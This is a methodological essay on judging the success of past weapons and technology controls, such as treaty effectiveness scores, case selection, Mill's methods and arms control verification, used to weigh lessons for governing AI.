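Biological weapons posed a real danger, but evidence about how states behaved was missing. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force a month after the Asilomar conference. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it did not create an inspectorate. More than 180 states have joined.

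During the 1970s the Soviet government built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, and some of them used the new genetic techniques. While five Soviet scientists were joining the consensus at Asilomar, their government was working on the misuse that the organisers had left off the agenda.

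In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a violation, but some prominent Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Much more became known in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

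A researcher listing arms control successes in 1978 would have had good reason to include the Biological Weapons Convention. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and nobody had proved a violation. By 1993 the same researcher would have had to remove it, or at least add a large qualification, because outsiders had since learned of violations that were already under way in the 1970s.

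The mistake was treating the lack of known violations as evidence of obedience. Without inspectors, outsiders would probably have seen no violations in the first few years whether or not the Soviet Union was cheating. For each case, it helps to ask how a violation would have been discovered, and to enter "unknown" under "rules obeyed" if there is no good answer. The still vague Shenzhen agreement between Washington and Beijing on military AI would get "unknown" for now.

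Calling the convention a plain failure would also go too far. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* still ranks it among the most important treaties in its field, and it may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes. But the United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so its later restraint cannot clearly be credited to it. Judging the convention's effect requires comparing what countries did with what they would have done without it.

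### A score for treaties

Helm and Sprinz (1999), two researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, built that comparison into a formula:

score = (actual − no treaty) / (best possible − no treaty)

Each term measures the same thing, such as the percentage by which countries cut a pollutant. "No treaty" is the cut they would have made without the agreement, which Helm and Sprinz estimated from interviews with policy experts. "Best possible" is the cut that would minimise the countries' total cost of pollution damage and clean-up. A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved the best possible result.

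They applied the formula to a 1985 agreement on sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. It required its members to cut emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. The European countries in the study, including some that had not signed, cut theirs by 49%. Judged by obedience to the target, this looks like a triumph. But the estimated cut without a treaty was 41%, and the best possible cut was 62%. The treaty therefore achieved 8 of a possible 21 percentage points, a score of 0.38. (Helm and Sprinz give 0.39, presumably because they calculated it before rounding the percentages.)

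The result depends heavily on the no-treaty guess. If the actual and best possible cuts stay at 49% and 62%, it moves like this:

| Guessed cut without a treaty | Score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 |
| 35% | 0.52 |
| 41% | 0.38 |
| 45% | 0.24 |
| 49% | 0 |

Two experts can therefore agree about every measured emission and still disagree about whether the treaty achieved more than half of what was possible or nothing. In Helm and Sprinz's method, the guess about emissions without a treaty is also used to calculate the best possible cut, so changing the guess would in practice change the best possible cut too.

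The best possible cut is uncertain. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, assume that each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the one before. When they assume instead that every tonne does equal damage, which they consider less realistic, the best possible cut rises from 62% to 76% and the score falls from 0.39 to 0.24.

A country with better results can get a lower score. France cut its sulphur emissions by 66% and Hungary by 54%. But the experts thought France would have cut 65% anyway and Hungary only 32%, so France scores 0.08 and Hungary 0.62.

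Helm and Sprinz reject using the treaty's own target as the best possible result because negotiators could then earn a high score by setting an easy target. They cite George Downs and colleagues, who warned that many treaties have high compliance because they require little that governments don't already want to do.

Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, objected that people disagree about what "best possible" means. He also pointed out that the score ignores side effects and the distribution of costs, so a treaty could do more harm than good overall and still score well. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, reply that the formula also works with other standards of success, and that errors in the no-treaty guess matter less in comparisons between scores with similar errors. That defence is fair for two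 periods of the same treaty but less convincing for two treaties on different subjects, where there is little reason to expect similar errors.

The formula also shows the problem with recombinant DNA. If the experiments would have caused almost no harm without rules, even perfect rules could have prevented very little. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both close to zero, so the score for harm avoided is meaningless.

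### What evaluations of 53 treaties found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a synthesis of research on the effects of treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

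Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security, and some seemed to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with an increase in child labour.

Hoffman's team counted a treaty as successful if it moved some measured result in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted results as different as tariffs and torture into z-statistics so it could compare them. A z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. It shows how clearly the effect differs from zero, so a small effect in a large dataset can get the same value as a large effect in a small one. Unlike Helm and Sprinz's score, it doesn't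 measure how much of the problem the treaty solved.

Both methods cover the 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides. Helm and Sprinz estimate that emissions fell 14% under the protocol and would have fallen 11% without it, and they give it a score of 0.31. The 11% came from a single expert. Hoffman's team found the protocol less successful than the trade and finance treaties, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Both findings can be right, because a gain of three percentage points is hard to distinguish from zero.

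A treaty's measured effect also depends on the starting date. Effects were largest in studies that measured from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that the negotiations influence governments more than the legal obligations do. Studies of the same treaty can also disagree. One found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention Against Torture, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely.

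The team advises governments that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Down To Earth reports that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, therefore, the evidence for enforcement comes from only two treaties, both environmental. None of the security treaties the team evaluated had enforcement mechanisms, so they could not test whether enforcement works for those treaties.

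The synthesis also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1987 and would leave out an AI treaty between the United States and China.

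## List the possible cases, then choose among them

Hoffman's team could evaluate only treaties that governments had adopted and someone had then studied. Its 53 therefore exclude proposals abandoned in committee and technologies that people gave up before anyone drafted a rule. Estimating how often attempts to limit a technology succeed, or explaining why they do, requires those cases as well.

People remember some cases and forget others. The Baruch Plan is well known, and Hatz finds that scholars mostly draw warnings from its failure. Few people remember radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust over a battlefield or a city. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into them and gave them up. In 1979 Washington and Moscow proposed a treaty against them that was never adopted, but as far as anyone knows, no army has fielded them. This case would count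 as a failure in a list of treaties and be missing from a list of weapons.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has tried to list the forgotten cases. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms control but not the technologies that nobody built, and so underestimate how often societies hold back. In an online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

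Some of the possible cases are delays. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Other cases are decisions not to go ahead with a technology. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

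Nuclear weapons programmes are one of the most useful groups of cases because we can at least try to count all of them, including those that never produced a bomb. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Since ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, 21 to 28 programmes, or about 70%, stopped short of a bomb. Looking only at those ten states would suggest that states that want the bomb get it. The 70% is a rough figure, though, and counting governments that merely considered a programme raises it. The programmes also ended in very different ways. Iraq lost its programme through defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed, while South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure.

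The obvious objection to Maas's list is that people dropped many of these technologies because they did not work or did not pay. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were heavy and limited electric cars to short trips. He credits concern about risks and treaty commitments with stopping Project Excalibur, an American plan for a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but the laser had also done worse in tests than its promoters promised. He credits treaties with ending Vietnam-era weather control, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before the treaty against hostile weather modification opened for signature.

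Maas accepts part of this. He writes that officials in some cases thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that they acted on moral concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure in only a few. He also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that if nobody built a technology, nobody could have. One way to avoid both mistakes is to ask what the people who dropped a technology believed at the time. If they expected it to work and be worth the money, and dropped it anyway, they showed restraint, even if engineers later decided that it would have failed.

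AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, includes a similar test in its definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern about harm to others. By October 2023 the group had investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the forgone benefit of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Some countries restrict nuclear power at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines to the public sooner. The group also lists Excalibur, but outside the main category, and has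 not investigated it.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives the main reason to doubt even these three, which is that it's unclear who could have profited. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from them. If so, the world passed up something valuable without any company having to resist a temptation.

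Korzekwa's cases also complicate the objection to Maas. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction around 1970 and the savings stopped. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown them to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked the experiments. So restraint may be part of the reason a technology "did not pay".

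Both lists contain only cases of restraint. These cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody ever holds back, since 16 of Maas's candidates would remain even if nine in ten turned out to be technologies that didn't work. The lists can't show how often people hold back, because they leave out the technologies that people worried about and then built. AI Impacts' cases also can't show that concern for others produces restraint, because the list includes only cases where that concern was present.

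### Which non-events count

Explaining why people hold back also requires cases in which they did not, and explaining why treaties succeed requires cases in which there was no treaty. But the number of non-events is almost unlimited. For example, on any given day, nearly every pair of countries does not sign an arms control agreement.

Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose in *The Possibility Principle* that a researcher should count a non-event as a negative case only if the outcome was possible. A case qualifies if at least one of the supposed causes was present, unless a known obstacle made the outcome impossible.

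One possible lesson is that states give up nuclear weapons programmes when a powerful ally promises to defend them. Iceland has such an ally and no nuclear weapons, but it never had a programme to give up, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure. France is a negative case because it had a programme and American protection through NATO, but still tested a bomb in 1960. Pakistan is another because it continued its programme despite heavy American pressure to stop, and such pressure is a rival explanation for why states give up.

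The principle is harder to apply when causes come in degrees, because the researcher must choose how much of a cause makes the outcome possible. *Appendix F* of a later study of state intervention reports an attempt to do this, and notes that any such cut-off is open to dispute. Setting it at the median of each variable, and then at the average, eliminated hardly any cases, probably because the study had already defined its population narrowly. The study then picked four cases at random from those where intervention had seemed most likely but had not happened. This is a sensible way to choose precedents too, because a researcher can learn more about the missing ingredient from a near miss than from a case where nobody tried.

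### When the choice of cases produces the lesson

The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that studying only successes can badly mislead researchers. In the 1980s many scholars wanted to know why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so fast. In all five, governments had kept tight control of trade unions during the years of fastest growth, so scholars concluded that controlling labour helped economies grow.

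Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that these scholars knew what fast-growing countries had in common, but not whether slow-growing countries had it too. So she scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression, using the US government's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

She reports the results as r-squared, the share of the variation in growth that goes along with differences in repression, on a scale from 0 to 1.

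| Countries compared | r-squared |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 0.56 |
| Developing countries generally | 0.07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

Among seven East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for more than half of the differences in growth. Across the developing world, the link almost disappeared, and the slight relationship that remained was in the opposite direction. Even if nobody picked the seven countries for their growth, choosing the region was almost the same as choosing the outcome, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Famous precedents have a similar problem when their success or failure is what made them famous, even if nobody picks them for that reason.

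Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree with the warning but doubt that Geddes's figures illustrate it. Choosing only cases with high outcomes should normally make a real link look weaker. In their invented example, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause across all cases, but by only 0.18 among the cases with high outcomes. A case with little of the cause can reach a high outcome only if something else raised it, and such cases flatten the fitted line. Geddes found the reverse, a link that was strong among fast growers and absent elsewhere.

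They suspect that her comparisons differ in other ways. Three of the seven East Asian countries seem to be missing from her group of more advanced countries. They also think that Chile and Argentina, which she scored as repressive and slow-growing, grew slowly because of crises that strong labour movements had helped to cause before the repression began. With these changes, they expect that the wider group would show a substantial link between repression and growth, and they call the result ambiguous. (With only seven countries, chance would produce an r-squared of 0.56 or more about one time in twenty even if repression had no effect.) Geddes herself says that her test does not disprove the theory. It does show that a pattern in one region is poor evidence of a pattern everywhere, which is the finding that matters for precedents.

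Collier and Mahoney also describe a mistake that researchers can make when they study famous cases closely. Extreme outcomes usually result from an unusual combination of circumstances, and a researcher who finds those circumstances may offer them as a general explanation. Someone who studies only the Montreal Protocol will learn a lot about what was special in the ozone negotiations but little about treaties in general. They argue that studying the case in more detail does not help, because the case remains just as unusual.

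Collier and Mahoney defend narrow comparisons when the cause may work differently outside a certain group of cases. When Geddes tested Skocpol's theory of revolutions on Latin America, she included Mexico in 1910, Bolivia in 1952 and Cuba in 1959. Skocpol had explicitly excluded all three, because she limited her argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies. Collier and Mahoney object that Geddes did not challenge that limit before going beyond it. Someone whose lesson covers only, say, technologies with military uses could make the same defence, but it is much more convincing if they state the limit before they hear about the exceptions.

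### When choosing by outcome is allowed

The methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba went further than Geddes, writing that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from cases that all have the same outcome. Collier and Mahoney think this too harsh. Such cases can eliminate explanations, since a factor missing from one success cannot be necessary for success. They can also suggest new explanations, and a researcher can compare the cases with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

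Claims about necessary conditions are the strongest exception. Dion's argument implies that only cases where the outcome occurred can contradict such a claim, so choosing cases by outcome is the right method for testing it.

Sekhon notes that Geddes's Latin American evidence against Skocpol is compelling only if the claim is that foreign threats are necessary or sufficient for revolution, and not if the claim is that they merely make it more likely.

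### Does control come only after a disaster?

One lesson about AI, that governments will act only after a disaster, shows how these rules work together. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the head of an AI company told the computer scientist Stuart Russell that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell himself told NDTV that only a disaster on that scale would jolt world leaders into acting.

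The claim is that a visible disaster is a necessary condition for control. To test it, control here means that a national government or a group of states adopted a rule restricting the technology. A visible disaster means that the technology publicly killed or badly injured people in the ten years before the rule. Four well-known cases fit the claim.

| | Control adopted | No control |
|---|---|---|
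| **Visible disaster** | *Titanic*, 1912, then the 1914 convention on safety at sea; poison gas in the First World War, then the 1925 Geneva Protocol; birth defects from thalidomide, then the American drug law of 1962; Chernobyl, 1986, then the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety | |
| **No visible disaster** | | |

The other three boxes are empty because nobody has looked for cases to put in them. If half of all controls would follow a disaster even when disasters weren't necessary, then by Dion's formula, four controls that all followed a disaster raise the probability that a disaster is necessary from 50% to 94%. But the formula only works if the researcher picked the cases without regard to whether there had been a disaster, and people remember these four partly because of the disaster. A researcher testing whether disasters are necessary can pick cases because they ended in controls, but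 picking only cases that also had a disaster guarantees that disasters will look necessary.

So the next step is to look for little-known controls and for disasters that did not lead to controls. The negative cases also have to satisfy the possibility principle, so in every uncontrolled case below, people seriously discussed control.

| | Control adopted | No control within ten years |
|---|---|---|
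| **Visible disaster** | The four cases above | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945; air raids on cities in the First World War; deaths of workers making leaded petrol, 1924 |
| **No visible disaster** | Treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967; American guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976; American ban on CFC spray cans, 1978, years before the ozone hole; treaty ban on blinding laser weapons, 1995 | Anti-satellite weapons, after Soviet-American talks in 1978 and 1979; cyber weapons, which Russia raised at the United Nations in 1998 |

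The lesson that control requires a disaster is wrong as stated, because four of the eight controls came without one. Visible disasters also do not always bring control. The great powers did not accept the Baruch Plan even after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but governments never adopted them as binding. American companies suspended sales of leaded petrol in 1925 but resumed them the next year, and national limits came about half a century later.

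These 13 cases can't show how often control follows a disaster, because they are not a random sample. Control followed in four of the seven cases with a disaster (57%) and four of the six without (67%), but a different selection would give different rates, so the comparison doesn't show that disasters make no difference. The cases can still refute a claim that allows no exceptions.

The rates do show why the possibility principle matters. Adding 20 harmless technologies, such as the zip and the ballpoint pen, that had no disaster and no special controls would lower the rate of control without a disaster from 67% to 15%. Disasters would then seem to make control nearly four times as likely. *Appendix F* plays down the danger of irrelevant cases because they should only hide a relationship, but in a table like this one they can also create one.

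One way to repair the lesson is to widen "disaster" to include scares and near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis before the 1963 test ban, or biologists' fears about tumour viruses. But almost every controlled technology has frightened somebody, so the condition would become trivial. Counting disasters in neighbouring fields would also make the condition too easy to meet. European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, when no such crop had caused a disaster but "mad cow" disease had just shaken trust in food regulators. The forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protest made this moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely.

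A better revision is to say that governments control a *valuable* technology only after a disaster. This fits the table fairly well. No army badly wanted nuclear weapons in orbit or lasers that blind, and spray cans could use other gases. Recombinant DNA fits less well, because scientists and companies wanted it very much. But the guidelines applied only to federally funded researchers, and the NIH soon relaxed them. The narrower lesson may be true, and it is more relevant to AI than the original. But it is a new claim, formed after seeing these cases, so it needs testing on others.

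Restrictions on nuclear power suggest that disasters do matter, though less simply than in Russell's forecast. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after Fukushima. France also lived through Chernobyl but kept its reactors. In California, an electricity company gave up its plan for a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, 22 years before Chernobyl, after a campaign by local opponents. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power often cite Fukushima, and suggests that either the disaster changed people's minds or people who were already opposed found it useful to mention.

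Researchers have been able to test a whole population of cases for natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years. It controlled for income, the type of hazard and the quality of policies at the start, and found that countries with more frequent or more severe events did not generally improve their policies for reducing disaster risk more than others did. Natural hazards differ from technologies in that governments cannot ban them. Still, if disasters reliably led governments to reform, we would expect some sign of it in these results.

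### Picking two cases from the list

Few people have time to study 13 cases closely, let alone 160. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes seven ways of choosing cases, and the right one depends on the purpose. Extreme or deviant cases are good for finding new ideas. To find out whether a supposed cause has an effect, and how large, the usual advice is to compare two cases that are alike in every relevant way except that cause.

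Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer, in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested such advice by simulation, where the right answer is known in advance. They generated artificial cases in which the outcome was the sum of a cause, a confounder and random noise. The true effect was 1.0, meaning that one more unit of the cause added one unit to the outcome. They then picked two cases by a fixed rule and estimated the effect from that pair alone:

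estimated effect = (difference in outcome) / (difference in cause)

They did this for 1,000 samples and calculated the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical distance between estimate and truth that gives extra weight to large errors. With 100 cases to choose from, the rules performed very differently.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Error |
|---|---|
| Far apart in the cause, alike in the confounder | 0.36 |
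| Far apart in the cause | 0.41 |
| Far apart in the cause and the outcome, alike in the confounder | 1.56 |
| Alike in the confounder | 6.9 |
| Far apart in the outcome | 12.8 |
| At random | 17.3 |

The large errors come from dividing by a small number. Among 100 simulated cases, the two that differ most in the cause are about 5 units apart. The confounder and the noise typically shift the gap in outcomes by about 2 units, so the estimate misses by roughly 2/5, or 0.4. If the two cases differ by only 0.1 in the cause, the same disturbance makes the estimate miss by 2/0.1, or 20. About one random pair in 18 is at least that close. (The paper gives the size of the noise as 1 in one place and 1.5 in another. Its results fit 1, which this arithmetic assumes.)

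A handful of such pairs dominates the average, so the difference between 12.8 and 17.3 means little. When Plümper and colleagues reran the same setting, random choice and choice by outcome both came out at about 7. A more useful comparison is how often a pair gives the wrong direction, making a helpful policy look harmful. By the same arithmetic, that happens with about 30% of random pairs and fewer than 1% of pairs chosen by the best rule.

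Choosing a pair for its contrast in outcomes has a second fault. In the simulation, the cause, the confounder and luck matter equally, so two cases with very different outcomes usually differ in all three. Someone who attributes the whole gap to the cause will tend to estimate its effect at about 3 when it is really 1. People make this mistake when they compare the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, *because* one worked and the other disappointed, and then explain the gap by whichever difference interests them. Even with the best rule in the simulation, also selecting for a contrast in outcomes raised the error from 0.36 to 1.56.

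A longer list reduces error, which is the practical reason for collecting forgotten cases. The error of the best rule rose to 0.52 when there were 20 cases to choose from instead of 100. Separately, it roughly doubled, to about 0.7, when the cause and the confounder nearly always occurred together. The error of the better rules also roughly doubled when the researcher recorded only whether each case succeeded, because a narrow success then looks the same as a complete one. That is a good reason to grade treaties on a scale before comparing them, as Helm and Sprinz do.

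The error of 0.36 is close to a best case. Plümper and colleagues' imaginary researcher knew what the confounder was, measured it perfectly and studied a cause that had the same effect everywhere. Nobody who compares nuclear weapons with spray cans has any of these advantages. The ranking of the rules is more reliable, since the same few performed best in every setting the team tried.

Under this rule, comparing Italy and France cannot measure how a disaster affects policy, because both countries experienced the same one, Chernobyl. The comparison may still help to explain why the effect varied, since the two neighbours had opposite policies afterwards. Plümper and colleagues say that their advice also applies to comparing a single case at two dates. Italy in 1985 and Italy in 1987 do differ in the cause, but it is hard to find out what else changed in between.

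## Compare the cases with each other

The usual advice for comparing two cases is to pick a pair alike in everything except the supposed cause. This advice goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who described several methods of finding causes in 1843. Political scientists have adopted two of them. The method of agreement compares cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they share. The method of difference compares a case where the outcome occurred with one where it did not, and looks for the one circumstance that differs.

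Suppose the outcome is a rule that governments or scientists adopted and mostly kept. The three standard precedents then look like this:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists had warned of the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The American government backed the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A treaty bound governments | Yes | No | Yes |
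| International inspectors checked compliance | Yes | No | No |
| **Rule adopted and mostly kept** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method of agreement eliminates the treaty and the inspectors, because the DNA guidelines worked without either, and leaves the scientists' warnings and American backing. But both were also present in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan and several physicists who had built the bomb were calling for international control. The plan failed, so the two together are not sufficient. They might still be necessary, though by Dion's formula three cases are weak evidence that a condition as common as a scientist's warning is necessary.

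The method of difference does no better with the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it needs two cases that differ in only one respect. Between 1946 and 1968, the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, Stalin died, the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, and the IAEA began inspecting nuclear plants. The proposal also changed, from a monopoly for one international authority to a bargain that let five states keep their weapons. Any of these changes might explain why the later attempt succeeded.

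Mill wrote that learning whether tariffs enrich a country would require two nations alike in everything except their tariffs, and he thought no such pair would ever be found. *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (2025) reports that few social scientists had heard of his methods in 1970 but that they became standard within a decade, although Mill had objected to any use of them in the social sciences.

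### What the methods assume

Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that researchers who use these methods on a handful of cases must assume that a cause works every time, that they have recorded every case without error, that the outcome can have only one cause, and that no cause depends on another for its effect. He considers these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes.

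The precedents violate all four assumptions. For example, warnings from scientists may well make control more likely without guaranteeing it, but a strict user of Mill's methods would rule them out as a cause because control failed once despite them, in 1946.

A single wrong entry can distort the comparison even more. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a strict judge might change the treaty's result from "yes" to "no". Of the two successes and one failure, only the failure would then have had international inspectors, and anyone applying the method of difference would conclude that inspectors cause rules to fail.

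There is also little reason to expect a single cause to explain all the cases. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, the biologists wanted to keep politicians out of their laboratories, and the ozone treaty looked cheaper once chemical companies expected to have substitutes. Some causes also work only in combination. For example, satellites help to police a treaty only if it limits something they can see, such as missile silos, rather than biological weapons.

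Sekhon would drop the requirement that the outcome always follow the cause, and compare the outcome's probability with and without the cause. That allows for exceptions, but it takes enough cases to estimate both probabilities. Only one of the three precedents, recombinant DNA, had no treaty, which leaves a single case for estimating the probability without one.

### How often a cause fits by accident

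Three cases allow eight patterns of presence and absence, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no. Take a factor that has nothing to do with the outcome and is present in any given case half the time. It has a one in eight chance of matching the outcome in all three cases. If a researcher considers ten such factors, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ = 74%.

Ten is not many. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, summarise what two legal scholars think decides whether limits on a weapon succeed. Sean Watts has six factors, including the weapon's effectiveness, its novelty and its public notoriety. Rebecca Crootof has eight, including whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether the ban is narrow and clear, and which countries support it. The two lists overlap, but if all 14 factors were separate, the risk of an accidental fit would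 be higher still:

| Number of cases | Chance of an accidental fit, 10 factors | Chance of an accidental fit, 14 factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 85% |
| 5 | 27% | 36% |
| 8 | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |

These figures understate the chance of a match by luck, for two reasons. First, a researcher who also accepts a factor that is *absent* exactly when the outcome occurs has two chances in eight with each factor, which raises the 74% to 94%. Second, many proposed factors are common. A factor that is present 80% of the time will appear in all three successes about half the time by luck, so with ten such factors a match is practically certain.

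The simplest protection is to name one factor before looking at the cases, which lowers the chance of an accidental fit back to one in eight. The other protection is to find more cases.

### Six treaties that count as two

More cases help less than the table suggests, because it treats the cases as independent. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union took the leading part in six treaties, on nuclear tests (1963), weapons in orbit (1967), non-proliferation (1968), biological weapons (1972), long-range missiles (1972) and intermediate-range missiles (1987). When relations between the two countries improved or worsened, every negotiation then under way was affected.

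Negotiators also copy earlier treaties. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, notes that the London naval treaties of the 1930s built on the Washington naval treaty of 1922, and that the Balkan arms agreement of 1996 followed the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who in the 1880s objected to a comparison of marriage customs on the grounds that neighbouring societies might have the same custom because one had borrowed it from the other.

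A formula from survey statistics gives a feel for the loss. If every pair of cases has the same correlation *r*, then *n* cases carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that knowing how one case turned out tells you nothing about the next, and 1 means that they always turn out the same. Six cases correlated at 0.5 carry the information of 6/3.5, or about 1.7. At 0.2 they are worth three. What the cases have in common does not average out, so at 0.5 even a hundred of them are worth slightly less than two. Nobody can measure *r* for six treaties, so the sensible use of the formula is to try several values and see whether the conclusion survives.

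Similar cases are more useful for explaining why one attempt succeeded and another failed, because whatever two cases share cannot explain the difference between them. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which capped long-range missiles and bombers, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The two governments had the same quarrels in both negotiations, so something else must explain the different results, perhaps the weapons.

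### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, some 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals who cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for less money, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals hardly ever do this. Fear of cheating explains only part of it, since a government can let inspectors in to prove that it isn't cheating. But inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn how to destroy them, or see how weak the rest of the army is. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

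In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. If both sides value the future almost as much as the present, a deal deters cheating when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal, which the cheater loses once the programme succeeds or is detected. *G* is the gain from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to get them. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, τ must be at least 33% if the programme has a 10% chance of success per period. If that chance doubles to 20%, the required detection rate rises to 88%.

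So a deal needs a minimum level of openness, which rises with the speed of the forbidden programme. Openness also has a maximum, beyond which the watcher would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. The model predicts agreements without inspections where spies and satellites can see enough, agreements with inspections where inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side is complying, and no agreement where they would learn too much.

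Coe and Vaynman check these predictions in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the naval treaties had no provision for inspection. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. But Britain did not want to reveal to France how few military supplies it had.

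In the 1990s, Iraqi officials obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

The third setting is the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile leaving the site but did not reveal the design of permitted ones.

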